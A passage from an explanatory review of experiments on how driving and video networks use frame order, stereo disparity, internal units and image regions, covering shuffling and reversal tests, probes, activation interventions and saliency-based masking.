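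Shuffling the frames hurt performance most on actions with large movements in one direction, such as moving something down, and slightly improved it on a few nearly static actions. Steering and throttle show a similar contrast, since the direction of a turn matters, while forward driving hardly ever varied in direction in those recordings.

Zhou and colleagues' test measures something different from the Berkeley one, though. A network trained on shuffled frames can learn to use other cues, so its score shows whether the task can be done without frame order. Shuffling the input of a network already trained on ordered frames shows whether that network depends on order. Training on shuffled frames also avoids testing the network on unfamiliar input. Applying this test to a driving network would require training a second copy on shuffled clips. If predicting throttle doesn't require order, the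 copy should do it almost as well as the original.

*Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared I3D, a network whose filters span several frames, with a version whose filters each cover a single frame. The researchers trained both networks on videos in their normal order and tested them on reversed videos, as the Berkeley team later did.

| Network | Videos | Accuracy, normal order | Accuracy, reversed |
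|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (filters span frames) | Kinetics (YouTube activities) | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| I3D (filters span frames) | Something-Something | 45.8% | 15.2% |
| Single-frame filters | Kinetics (YouTube activities) | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Single-frame filters | Something-Something | 34.4% | 35.2% |

I3D's score of 15.2% on reversed clips is less than half that of the network that could barely use order. Losing a cue would not lower the score that far, so the reversed motion must have pushed I3D towards wrong answers, much as it made the Berkeley network steer the wrong way. The same design also ignored direction on one set of videos and depended on it on another, which supports the view that the difference between steering and throttle came more from the recordings than from the architecture. *Interpreting video features* (2020) found the same dependence on the videos in a recurrent network,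 which processes frames one after another. Reversal badly hurt both this network and I3D on Something-Something, but both still performed well on KTH, a collection of simple human actions.

### Order in current video models

Recent tests mostly concern large models that answer questions about video in words, and many of these models make little use of frame order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames barely affected such models, and that Qwen3-VL improved slightly on one set of videos, from 55.1% to 55.4%. On the same task, shuffling greatly reduced the accuracy of networks trained only on vision. *Speed in the Blind Spot* found that vision-language models tested on driving scenes also rarely used frame order.

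The effect of shuffling also depends on the question. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on very brief events, shuffling the frames cut the overall accuracy of three models by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. The model that lost most fell from 21.4% to 11.0% on counting questions, because counting requires telling one occurrence from the next. It did no worse on questions about whether an event was visible.

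In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained four open models to answer questions about events in video and compared ordered with shuffled input. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the uncertainty interval for the advantage of correct order included zero. They caution that shuffling doesn't remove all information about time, since the state of the objects can reveal which frame came first.

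Their caution applies to driving video too. A van looks larger in later frames, so a system that assumed the car was moving forwards could sort shuffled frames by the van's size and recover the turn. The Berkeley network's steering collapsed on shuffled frames, which shows that it didn't sort them this way, but the frames could still have contained information about the turn.

*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when training examples force a model to use frame order. For two possible answers, the unordered set of frames must have the same probability distribution under both answers. A model that ignores order then cannot do better than always choosing the more common answer. One way to build such examples is to pair each clip with its reversal, so that an object speeding up in one slows down in the other.

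By this definition, neither of the Berkeley network's tasks required it to use the order of the frames. In any order, the frames of a right-hand bend show a path bending right, and the frames of a fast drive are more spread out than those of a slow one. The network still learned to rely on order for steering, perhaps because the shift of the picture between frames was easier to learn than the shape of an unmarked trail.

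Luan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 artificial clips, most of them built so that frame order mattered, and tested it on TOMATO, a set of motion questions meant to require more than one frame. Training raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 54.6% on ordered frames, but only from 23.3% to 25.6% on shuffled ones. When clips were played in reverse and the correct answer had an opposite, such as speeding up for slowing down, the trained model chose the opposite 54.5% of the time, up from 19.9% before training. A copy trained on the same clips with their frames shuffled gained only 4.3 points on TOMATO, so most of the improvement came from learning to use frame order rather than from extra practice with moving objects.

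## Does the network use the difference between its two cameras?

The Berkeley network received video from two cameras, so it could have used stereo disparity as well as motion. To test whether disparity contributed to the playback result, Yellapragada and colleagues repeated the experiment after swapping the two camera views, and again after removing the difference between them.

### How large the difference is

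The pinhole equation, *x = fX/Z*, also gives the disparity. Suppose two parallel cameras sit side by side, a distance *B* apart. An object that is a distance *X* to the right of the left camera is only *X − B* to the right of the right camera. Its image therefore appears at *fX/Z* in the left picture and at *f(X − B)/Z* in the right one. Subtracting the second position from the first gives the disparity:

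*d = fB/Z*

With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 0.12 metres apart (an illustrative spacing), the disparity is 30 pixels for an object 2 metres away and 6 pixels for one 10 metres away. Disparity does not depend on *X*, so an object at a given distance has the same disparity wherever it appears across the picture. The optic flow from driving forward, by contrast, falls to zero at the point the car is heading for, where an obstacle matters most.

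Away from that point, though, a feature can shift more over ten frames of motion than it does between the two cameras. At 0.1 metres per frame, a feature that starts 5 metres away and 100 pixels off centre moves outwards by about 22 pixels over the ten frames, while its initial disparity is 12 pixels.

A network could also combine disparity with flow, using disparity to find the distance, which flow alone doesn't give. A disparity of 12 pixels puts the point 5 metres away, and at that distance a shift of 2 pixels per frame means the car is moving about 0.1 metres per frame. A network that worked out the car's speed this way would need both cameras.

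### What swapping and removing do

| Images given to the network | Disparity at 2 metres | Disparity at 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right as recorded | 30 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Left and right swapped | −30 pixels | −6 pixels |
| The same image in both inputs | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the cameras reverses the sign of every disparity but keeps its size. The formula turns a negative disparity into a negative distance, so no object in front of two parallel cameras can produce one. Feeding one image to both inputs sets every disparity to zero, which normally means that something is extremely far away. Both changes leave the motion and the contents of each picture intact.

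Comparing the network's responses to the two manipulations can show whether it uses the sign of the disparity or only its size. A network that used only the size would respond to removing the disparity but not to swapping the two cameras' images, whereas one that also used the sign could respond to both.

Giving the network the left camera's picture twice removes the disparity, but it also shifts the view slightly to the left. The network might steer a little to the right to compensate, as NVIDIA's network does for off-centre views, even if it doesn't use disparity. Repeating the test with the right camera's picture would reveal this, since the steering should then shift to the left.

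### What the Berkeley test can show

Neither swapping the cameras nor removing the disparity altered how steering and throttle responded to playback speed. The team concluded that changes in steering and throttle depended more on motion than on stereo. They also cited earlier work suggesting that stereo depth is harder for convolutional networks to learn than other features.

The result suggests that the network did not combine flow with disparity to calculate its speed. If it had, removing the disparity should have disrupted the throttle's response to playback speed. The result fits the team's view that throttle depended on temporal variance, which a network can measure without estimating distance.

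But whether stereo changes the effect of speed is a different question from whether stereo affects driving at all. These invented throttle values show how the answers could differ:

| Clip | Normal speed | Triple speed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal disparity | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Disparity removed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Tripling the speed raises throttle by 0.10 in both rows, so the response to speed doesn't depend on stereo. But removing the disparity lowers throttle by a third at normal speed. In statistical terms, stereo has a main effect but no interaction with speed.

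Yellapragada and colleagues reported tests of frame order both at normal speed and combined with speed changes, but they reported the stereo test only combined with speed changes. Stereo could be tested at normal speed by comparing the network's predictions for normal-speed clips with and without natural disparity, which would require no new recordings.

Using steady clips also limits the result, because the car in them rarely has to react to anything nearby. Disparity is largest for near objects, so a network that used it mainly to avoid them could have shown no sensitivity to stereo in this test.

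### A different conclusion in the talk slides

The 2018 paper describes the stereo results as robust to changes in disparity, but two members of the Berkeley group, Hornauer and Yellapragada, described the test differently in a talk. Their undated slides, *Studying Autonomous Driving Corner Cases Powered by the Jetson TX Series*, list the same three conditions: normal, reversed and no stereo. Hornauer and Yellapragada conclude that "more natural camera differences are preferred", which they call evidence for "potential stereo disparity sensitivity".

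The slides don't define "preferred". If it means that natural disparity produced stronger or more accurate predictions, both statements could be true, as in the invented example. This reading is plausible because the slides use the same wording for frame order, which strongly affected steering. But the speakers may also have interpreted the same plots more generously in the talk than in the paper. The slides are undated, so they don't show which conclusion came later.

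It is therefore safer to rely on the paper's narrower finding that playback speed still had an effect under both changes to stereo. It is still unknown whether disparity affected the network's driving in other ways.

### Training a robot with one camera

An earlier project tested the value of stereo by training a second network without it. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (LeCun, Muller and colleagues, 2005) describes DAVE, a 50-centimetre truck that learned to steer around obstacles from a human driver's example. Its two cameras were 110 millimetres apart. The network received one pair of images at a time, so it could not use optic flow, and removing the disparity between the images left only the cues available in a single picture.

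The design favored the use of stereo. Four of the six feature maps in the first layer received images from both cameras and could learn to compare them. The team also shrank the images less horizontally than vertically to preserve disparity.

Tampuu and colleagues write in their survey that the two cameras enabled DAVE's network to extract distance, but the results of the project's own test are more complicated. In that test, described in Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the team trained one copy of the network with the same camera feeding both inputs, and another with one camera's image and the difference between the two images. The team measured how often each network chose the same direction as the human driver (left, straight or right) on about 31,800 test frames.

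| Images given during training and testing | Agreement with the driver | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras | 64.1% | 1.24 |
| One camera and the difference between the two | 63.6% | 1.25 |
| One camera, fed to both inputs | 62.7% | 1.27 |

The second camera added only 1.4 percentage points. Even that gap is uncertain, because neighbouring frames look very similar and the test frames came from only about 375 clips. The order of the three results fits disparity helping a little, but random differences between training runs could also produce gaps this small.

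The small gain may be partly due to how the team collected the data. The human driver wore video goggles that showed the picture from only one of the cameras, so the steering that the network learned to copy could not have depended on disparity. Unlike the network, though, the driver could see motion.

Net-Scale Technologies also placed various objects in front of the robot indoors and found that the two-camera and one-camera networks behaved alike in most cases. But the team also built scenes that required depth information, and in these only the two-camera network succeeded. The report gives no counts, so this evidence is informal, but it suggests that the two-camera network had learned to use disparity and that the ordinary test frames seldom required it.

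The same could have been true of the Berkeley network. An average over ordinary clips can show almost no effect of stereo even if the network relies on it in a few unusual ones.

### Giving the network distances directly

Hornauer and colleagues trained two nearly identical networks in a simple room with two obstacles. One received the raw stereo images, and the other received greyscale depth pictures computed beforehand from the stereo pairs, with brightness representing distance. They then had both networks drive through a cluttered room that neither had seen.

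The network with raw images drove an average of 5.32 metres over 24 runs before it hit something, got stuck or reached the other side. The one with depth images averaged 9.78 metres over 28 runs. The gap is large compared with the standard deviations across runs, which were 2.22 and 3.09 metres.

The depth images came from the stereo pairs, so both networks had access to the same disparity. If the first network had learned to extract distance reliably, changing rooms should have affected it less. It may instead have learned what the walls and obstacles in the training room looked like. But converting the images to depth also removes colour and most surface patterns, so some of the improvement may have come from removing misleading details rather than from making distance easier to use.

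### Judging distance from one picture

A single picture contains several cues to distance, and two of them follow simple formulas. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has an image *fH/Z* pixels high, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, so it looks smaller when it is further away. If the object stands on flat ground and the camera is a height *Y* above it, the point where the object touches the ground appears *fY/Z* pixels below the horizon, so this point is closer to the horizon in the image when the object is further away.

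The second formula is the disparity formula with the camera's height in place of the spacing between the cameras. On a model car with a camera 0.3 metres above the ground, the contact point would be 75 pixels below the horizon at 2 metres and 15 pixels below it at 10 metres, compared with disparities of 30 and 6 pixels. If the ground is flat and the camera stays level, one picture gives a larger signal than the disparity between two, and the network doesn't have to match objects between pictures to get it.

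Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which of these cues MonoDepth had learned. MonoDepth is a network that estimates distances from one image. It doesn't drive, but it outputs a distance for every part of the image, so the effect of a cue is easier to measure than in a steering value.

They cut out objects, mostly cars, from KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a moving car, and pasted them into other KITTI scenes. They placed each car where one could plausibly be, such as an empty lane, and moved it in steps from its original distance to three times as far away.

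Take a car 1.5 metres tall, seen by a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 500 pixels. At 10 metres, its image is 75 pixels tall and touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. At 30 metres, both values are 25 pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon changed the two together, then each one separately:

| What changed with distance | Image height, 10 to 30 metres | Contact point below horizon, 10 to 30 metres | MonoDepth's estimate |
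|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 75 to 25 pixels | 75 to 25 pixels | Close to the correct distance |
| Position only | Stays at 75 pixels | 75 to 25 pixels | Increases, slightly too far, with more scatter |
| Size only | 75 to 25 pixels | Stays at 75 pixels | Does not change |

MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on vertical position. Size played some part, since the estimates became more scattered when it stayed fixed, but changing size alone had no effect. People viewing the same scenes would probably expect a shrinking car to seem further away, so we can't rely on intuition to tell which cue a network has learned.

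A network that relies on vertical position can misjudge distance when a car brakes, because the nose dips and the whole picture shifts. The network has to correct for that shift. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated this tilt by cropping images at different heights, and found that MonoDepth corrected for only about 71% of the shift. If the picture shifted by 10 pixels, about 3 would remain uncorrected. For the car at 30 metres, that would change the estimate to about 27 or 34 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Disparity would hardly change, because both pictures shift together.

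The network also needed a strong edge where an object met the ground. It often missed a pasted refrigerator or dog, neither of which appeared in its training images, but detected them once van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow underneath. It detected a plain black triangle too. This may be one reason the PilotNet saliency maps highlighted the bottoms of other cars. However, they tested a single network trained on one collection of images, and a steering network may use that edge differently.

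### Scenes that would require stereo

These results suggest that a better stereo test for a driving network would use scenes where the cues in a single picture are misleading. Suppose a branch hangs into the path 2 metres ahead and ends at the height of the camera. It doesn't touch the ground, and its tip is level with the horizon, so a network that relied on vertical position would judge it to be distant. Optic flow is also weak near the centre of the picture, but the disparity between the two cameras' images is still 30 pixels.

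The experimenter could compare the network's throttle when it receives both cameras' images with its throttle when one image is fed to both inputs, then repeat the comparison on the same path without the branch. The second comparison would measure how much the unusual input changes throttle when there is no branch to avoid. If removing the disparity raised throttle only when the branch was there, the network must have been using stereo to slow down for it.

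A simulator would also let researchers change the disparity in measured steps. For example, moving the virtual cameras from 0.12 to 0.24 metres apart would double every disparity. A network that relied on stereo would then respond as if the branch were 1 metre away.

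## What do the responses show about the network's inner units?

In 2018, the Berkeley team concluded from the steering results that their network contained optical flow filters. This is a claim about the network's units, the small calculations that make up each layer. A unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, usually replaces a negative result with zero, and passes on the resulting number, called its activity. An optical flow filter would be a unit whose activity is high when the picture slides one way and low when it slides the other, across many scenes.

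Since the steering depended on the direction of motion, some calculation inside the network must depend on it too, but that calculation could happen late in the network. If the network only compares the first and last frames, a layer near the output could subtract the path's position in one from its position in the other, and no earlier unit would respond to motion.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
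|---|---|
| Steering depends on frame order | Change the order of the frames and measure the steering |
| The network contains flow filters | Slide many scenes in different directions and measure the activity of individual units |
| Steering uses those filters | Keep the video the same, change the activity of the filters and measure the steering |

The reversed and shuffled clips support the claim about frame order. The evidence about individual units is thinner.

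### Drawing a unit's preferred input

The team first got the idea of flow filters from patterns produced by a method called gradient ascent. The method starts with an image of random noise and computes one unit's activity. It then works out whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower that activity, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions, the noise becomes a pattern that strongly activates the unit.

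In the first layer, this is a roundabout way of printing the filter. Before any negative result becomes zero, a first-layer unit computes

*a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b*

where each *x* is a pixel value, each *w* is a weight learned in training and *b* is a constant. Raising the first pixel by 1 raises the activity by *w₁*, whatever the other pixels are. Every repetition therefore adds a little more of the same pattern, which is the weights themselves, as Yellapragada acknowledges in his dissertation. In deeper layers, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so different starting noise can lead to different patterns.

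A first-layer filter can still show whether a unit responds more to motion in one direction. Each filter of the early network consists of four small pictures, one for each frame from each camera. If one picture has a light stripe and the picture for the next frame has the same stripe slightly further left, the unit will respond more to leftward motion than to rightward motion. The team published four such filters but did not report how much more any unit responded to one direction, or how many units showed such a difference.

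The bigger problem is that these filters belong to the early two-frame network, not the later ten-frame network whose steering depended on frame order.

### Throttle-like units in the middle layers

The team repeated the playback test on the later network's hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. They plotted each unit's average activity on the faster and slower clips against its activity on the normal ones, as they had for steering and throttle. They then looked for units whose plots resembled the throttle plot.

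To do this they used linear support vector machines, which search for the straight line that best separates two groups of points. Suppose a unit's activity on three clips is 2, 5 and 8 at normal speed, 3, 6 and 9 on the fast versions, and 1, 4 and 7 on the slow ones. The activity alone doesn't identify the playback speed, since one slow clip gives 7 and one fast clip gives 3. But in the plot every fast point lies above the diagonal and every slow point below it, so a straight line separates the two groups perfectly.

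Yellapragada reports throttle-like units in every layer. Some became more active as the video sped up and others less active, a pattern he compares to neurons in the human brain. Both kinds could help control the throttle, because a later layer can give negative weights to the units that became less active. Throttle-like behaviour was most common in the fourth layer, became less common after it, and dominated again at the output.

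The dissertation shows this peak in a graph but gives no values in the text. It describes the measure as the average separability per unit in the graph's caption, but as the percentage of throttle-like units in the text. These can differ a great deal. For example, the average is 60% both in a layer where every unit separates 60% of the points and in one where a fifth of the units separate them perfectly and the rest do no better than chance, at 50%.

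An untrained network might also have units like these. Suppose a filter subtracts one frame from the next, and the picture is a patch of fine gravel in which each pixel is either +1 or −1. If the picture stands still, the frames match and the result is 0. If it moves so fast that the frames are unrelated, the result is 0 half the time and +2 or −2 otherwise, so its average size is 1. For a filter that adds the two frames, the average size falls from 2 to 1. Random weights will produce some filters of each type, and so some rising and some falling units. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the layer 4 peak came from learning to drive.

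The hidden-unit test also varied only playback speed. Without shuffled clips, it can't distinguish a unit that measures temporal variance from one that measures flow. It also provides little evidence about steering, the output for which the team claimed flow filters. Tracking the steering-like units would have been the most direct test of that claim. In 2018 the team wrote that they had found how both steering-like and throttle-like units were distributed across the layers, but three years later Yellapragada presented only the throttle-like units and described tracking the steering-like ones as an analysis that could still be done.

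### Reading speed from a whole layer

A network can also spread information over many units, so that no single one reveals it. Researchers can look for such information with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity, such as the car's speed, as a weighted sum of all the activities in a layer. They fit the probe's weights on some examples and test the probe on others, without changing the network.

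*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) used probes on models that forecast how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. These models take tracked positions, maps and traffic light states as input, not camera images. The probes classified speed as high, moderate, low or backwards from the models' internal activity. For one model, the probe was 94.5% accurate when the model had trained on Waymo recordings and 75.3% accurate when it had trained on another dataset, Argoverse 2.

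A high score shows that a weighted sum can extract the speed from the layer, but not that later layers extract it. Past speed was among the inputs to these models, so a layer could simply pass it on. Similarly, a probe might read the colour of the sky from a steering network even if that colour has no effect on the steering.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found that the most active features in current driving models can differ from those that most influence the choice of path. These models score many candidate paths and choose the best. To identify the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single features are often easier to interpret than single units. In one scene, the most active features were quite different from those that contributed most to the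 chosen path's score. For example, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight ahead.

### Changing the activity directly

A researcher can test whether a network uses some piece of information by keeping the input fixed and changing the activity of the network's inner units. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes the basic operation, in which the researcher replaces the activity at one layer with chosen values and lets the remaining layers compute the output as usual. If the output changes, the later layers must depend on what the researcher replaced.

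The Berkeley team reported no test of this kind, but their results suggest one. Suppose throttle is 0.30 on a normal clip and 0.40 on the fast version. The experimenter would play the fast version but hold the throttle-like units in layer 4 at their values from the normal clip. If throttle fell to 0.32, those units would account for 80% of the increase. If it stayed at 0.40, speed must affect throttle through other parts of the network. For steering, the experimenter could copy the activity of suspected flow filters from a reversed clip into the original clip. If the car then steered the other way, the network would be using those filters to steer.

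Taş and Wagner changed the layer's activity by adding a control vector, which has one number for each unit. To make one for speed, they compared the activity for slow and fast road users and extracted the main direction of the difference. Adding this vector made the model forecast faster motion, and subtracting it made the model forecast slower motion. With a version of the vector refined using a sparse autoencoder, a strength of −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%.

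They also found that, as they changed the strength of the vector, a straight line explained 97% of the variation in forecast speed in the model with 94.5% probe accuracy, but only 28% in the model with 75.3% accuracy. This suggests that information is easier to manipulate where it is easier to read, although the comparison covers only two models.

A vector that changes the output may still represent more than the feature it is named after. The angle between the speed vector and the vector that Taş and Wagner made for changing a pedestrian into a vehicle was only 10.9 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.98, so adding the speed vector moves the activity almost as far towards "vehicle" as along the speed direction. The intervention shows that the model uses this direction, but not that the direction represents speed alone. Other researchers have added directions found by probes to small language-based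 driving models, as in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) separately measured how a camera-based planner's internal features respond to changes in the image and how those features affect braking. They edited the front-camera image to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded how each sparse autoencoder feature changed. They then amplified the same features one at a time, without those edits, and measured how much harder the car braked.

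The two measurements would agree closely if the features that responded to a red light were also the ones that made the car brake. They had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues read this as evidence that responsive features tend to have the expected effect, but the tendency is weak. Imperfect edits may have hidden some of the agreement. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the Berkeley units, because greater activity in faster video may be a poor guide to whether a layer 4 unit raises the throttle.

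An intervention also can't show whether a feature is a sound basis for the network's output. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced features with their average values and found that those for a car ahead affected every score they examined, including the one for obeying traffic lights, even though a car is not a traffic signal. They suggest that the model had learned an association, because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a red light.

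### Inverting the contrast between frames

Vision scientists can test for motion filters more precisely with reverse-phi motion than by reversing or shuffling frames. In reverse-phi motion, a pattern moves while its light areas turn dark and its dark areas turn light from one frame to the next. People usually see it moving in the opposite direction.

Regular stripes show why. Suppose one light and one dark stripe together are 8 pixels wide, and the pattern moves 1 pixel to the right. Inverting its contrast has the same effect as shifting it another 4 pixels, so the combined change matches a shift of either 5 pixels to the right or 3 to the left. A filter that matches brightness over short distances responds more strongly to the 3-pixel shift, so the motion appears reversed and too fast. If the stripes move 3 pixels to the right instead, the same reasoning gives 1 pixel to the left, and the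 motion appears reversed and too slow.

Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, found both effects in a small network. They trained it to output the horizontal and vertical speed of photographs sliding behind a window in six-frame clips. They then showed it reverse-phi motion, in which white dots turned black as they moved. Units in both hidden layers now preferred the opposite direction, as neurons do in the macaque motion areas V1 and MT. The network also overestimated the speed of slow reverse-phi motion and underestimated that of fast motion.

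The researchers traced the speed errors to the balance between units tuned to opposite directions. With ordinary motion, the difference in activity between the two groups grew as the dots moved faster, but with reverse-phi, activity in both groups rose at about the same rate, so the relative difference shrank.

A network that tracked objects would respond differently, because the edge of a path is in the same place whichever side is lighter. People seem to use both methods. In an earlier study, Zhu and Warren asked people to walk behind a group of moving, textured objects. The walkers mostly followed the objects' outlines, even when the surface texture gave the opposite motion signal. Blurring the outlines weakened the walkers' response only when the two signals conflicted.

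*Comparing a Dual-stream Architecture with Single-stream CNNs to Simulate Vision* (Zhu, Serre and Warren, 2025) tested networks trained to estimate the objects' heading and speed on the same displays. Blur weakened the heading estimates in both conditions for four networks that process video in a single stream of layers, and for a standard model of filters that detect local motion. The researchers conclude that these networks work much like such filters and don't track features as people do. SlowFast, which processes video in two streams at different frame rates, did not reproduce the human pattern either.

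The same trick could test a driving network. For a clip of a right-hand bend, an experimenter could invert the contrast of every second frame, or only of the last five frames. The possible mechanisms predict different results:

| Possible mechanism | Every second frame inverted | Last five frames inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Steering uses local motion filters | Turns left | Still turns right, perhaps less sharply |
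| Steering tracks the position of the path | Turns right | Turns right |
| Throttle uses temporal variance | Rises sharply | Rises about as much |
| Throttle uses the average change between neighbouring frames | Rises sharply | Rises much less |

The throttle predictions follow from arithmetic. With either kind of inversion, a pixel 40 units brighter than mid-grey in a still picture is at +40 in five frames and −40 in the other five. Its standard deviation is therefore 40 units, more than the 34.5 units that triple playback speed gave in the earlier example of a shadow. But the pixel jumps by 80 units nine times when the contrast alternates and only once when the last five frames are inverted, so the average change between neighbouring frames is 80 units in the first case and about 9 in the second. This ninefold gap would separate variance from frame-to-frame change more clearly than shuffling,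 which raised the average change by a factor of 3.67.

The Berkeley network also sends its frames through a single stream of layers, so the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that its steering would reverse. But a photographic negative of a forest trail is an unfamiliar input, so the experimenter would need a control clip with all ten frames inverted, which keeps the motion normal. If the network still turned right on that clip but left on the alternating clip, the unfamiliar colours could not explain the reversal.

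### Flow filters from learning about self-motion

There is good evidence that a network can develop flow filters without being explicitly trained to. Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, trained a network called DorsalNet to estimate a camera's motion, such as its heading and rotation, from ten-frame clips recorded as the camera moved through simulated scenes. Units in the early layers came to respond most strongly to local motion in particular directions, and units in the highest layers responded to complex patterns of optic flow. The units' responses accounted well for recordings from single neurons in the dorsal pathway, the part of the primate visual system that processes motion.

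Networks trained to recognise human actions matched those neurons less well, even though their training videos were full of movement. This fits the earlier finding that I3D recognised YouTube activities just as well when the clips ran backwards.

The choice of video mattered as well as the task. When the researchers trained a network only to predict how a video would continue, its first layer developed direction-selective filters on the simulated walks but not on clips of human activities. Video from a moving car is more like the walks. Steering is also closely related to self-motion, because the speed at which the picture slides sideways shows how fast the car is turning. A driving network could therefore plausibly develop flow filters for the same reasons as DorsalNet. But the Berkeley network had to output a driver's commands instead of the camera's motion, and it could also have learned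 to predict those commands from the shape of the path.

A network also doesn't need units like those in the brain to estimate self-motion accurately. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compares convolutional networks with neurons in MSTd, a region of the dorsal pathway that responds to large patterns of flow. The networks estimated self-motion accurately, but their units' responses to flow matched the neurons' poorly. Similarly, the Berkeley network could have used the combined activity of many units to measure how the picture slid, without any single unit looking like a flow filter.

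## Which parts of the picture control the steering?

Changing the playback speed, frame order or disparity alters the whole picture at once. To find out where in the picture a cue lies, an experimenter has to alter only one part of it. Psychologists had already done this with human drivers. In *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, Land and Horwood (1995) used a simple simulator that showed only certain parts of a winding road, and measured how accurately people steered.

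The visible parts were horizontal strips about one degree high. At low speed, people steered as well with a single strip close to the car as with the whole road in view. At moderate to high speeds, they also needed a strip further away. Land and Horwood concluded that drivers use the far road to judge its curvature and the near road to correct their position in the lane. The drivers' errors fit this account. According to the summary in *The role of gaze and road edge information during high-speed locomotion* (Kountouriotis, Floyd and colleagues, 2011), they steered smoothly but strayed from their position when they couldn't see the near road, and held their position better but steered less smoothly when they couldn't see the far road.

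The height of a strip in the picture corresponds to a distance along the road. For a driver whose eyes are 1.1 metres above the ground, a strip 7.5 degrees below the horizon shows the road 1.1/tan 7.5°, or about 8.4 metres, ahead, and a strip 3 degrees below shows it about 21 metres ahead. *Investigating the Use of Visual Information in Lane Keeping Tasks* (Kolff, 2019) copied the original experiment's speed of 16.9 metres per second, at which a car reaches those two places in 0.5 and 1.2 seconds. Models of human steering typically assume that people steer by the road about one second ahead. At half the experiment's speed, the near strip is one second away, which may be why it was enough for slow driving.

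Kolff cites several later experiments that failed to reproduce the result. The original simulator's display may partly explain the discrepancy. It updated only about seven times a second, and at 72 updates a second the position of the strip mattered much less. In Kolff's own replication, drivers who had two strips looked at a point between them, where the road was hidden. The point they were steering by, estimated from how they steered, was also between the strips. They seem to have inferred the missing road from the parts they could see, so hiding a region doesn't necessarily remove the information it contained.

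Showing only one strip tests whether that part of the road is enough to steer by. Most experiments on networks instead alter one part of the picture and leave the rest, which tests whether the network can steer without that part.

### Shifting the highlighted pixels

PilotNet's saliency maps highlighted lane lines, the bottoms of cars and the edge of the grass. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues tested whether these places controlled the steering. They divided each picture into two classes of pixels. The salient class began with every pixel where the map was brighter than a threshold. The team then widened these regions by 30 pixels, because a unit in a deep layer draws on a broad patch of the picture and the pixels that contribute to a bright spot extend beyond it. They found the 30-pixel figure by trial. The remaining pixels formed the background class.

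They shifted the salient pixels sideways, kept the background in place, and gave the resulting picture to PilotNet. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole picture. For each shift size, they plotted the median change in steering over 200 pictures.

The curve for the whole picture shows how much PilotNet's steering changes when everything shifts. Such a shift looks much like the off-centre views that PilotNet learned to correct in training. Shifting only the salient pixels changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole picture, and in proportion to the shift. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

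The bright patches of a saliency map can fall on things a person would look at whether or not the network uses them to steer. The shift test checks the map against the network's steering. If the map had picked out the wrong places, the background curve would have been steeper than the salient-pixel curve. Both curves are necessary because a network that responded equally to every part of the picture would also have reacted to a shift of the salient pixels. The small response to background shifts rules this out.

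Widening the highlighted regions makes the test easier to pass. In a picture 200 pixels wide and 100 high, widening a single highlighted pixel by 30 pixels on every side produces a 61-by-61 square, nearly a fifth of the picture. If the salient class covered most of the road, shifting it would resemble shifting the whole picture, even if the map had highlighted the wrong details. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the class covered. Shifting randomly placed regions of the same total area would show how much the result depends on which pixels the map highlights.

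If the background had mattered a great deal in 40 of the 200 pictures, the median would also barely show it. Because all the salient pixels moved together, the test can't show whether PilotNet was following the lane lines, the parked cars or both.

### Masking one region at a time

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested regions separately. Their steering network had a built-in attention mechanism that divided the picture into a grid of 20 by 10 cells, gave each cell a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and multiplied each cell's features by its weight before computing the steering. Attention had little effect on accuracy. On one set of test drives, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

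A cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the steering, but a cell with a large weight need not affect it either. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The attention mechanism passes them on because something there might matter, and later layers may then ignore them. To separate the two cases, they added a step they call causal filtering:

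1. Enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the picture, 160 by 80 pixels, and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the map, placing more where the weights are higher.
3. Group points that lie close together in the picture and in time, and discard isolated ones. Each group is an attention "blob".
4. Draw the tightest outline without dents around each blob in each frame.
5. Set every pixel inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
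6. Keep the blob on the map if the prediction gets worse, and delete it otherwise.

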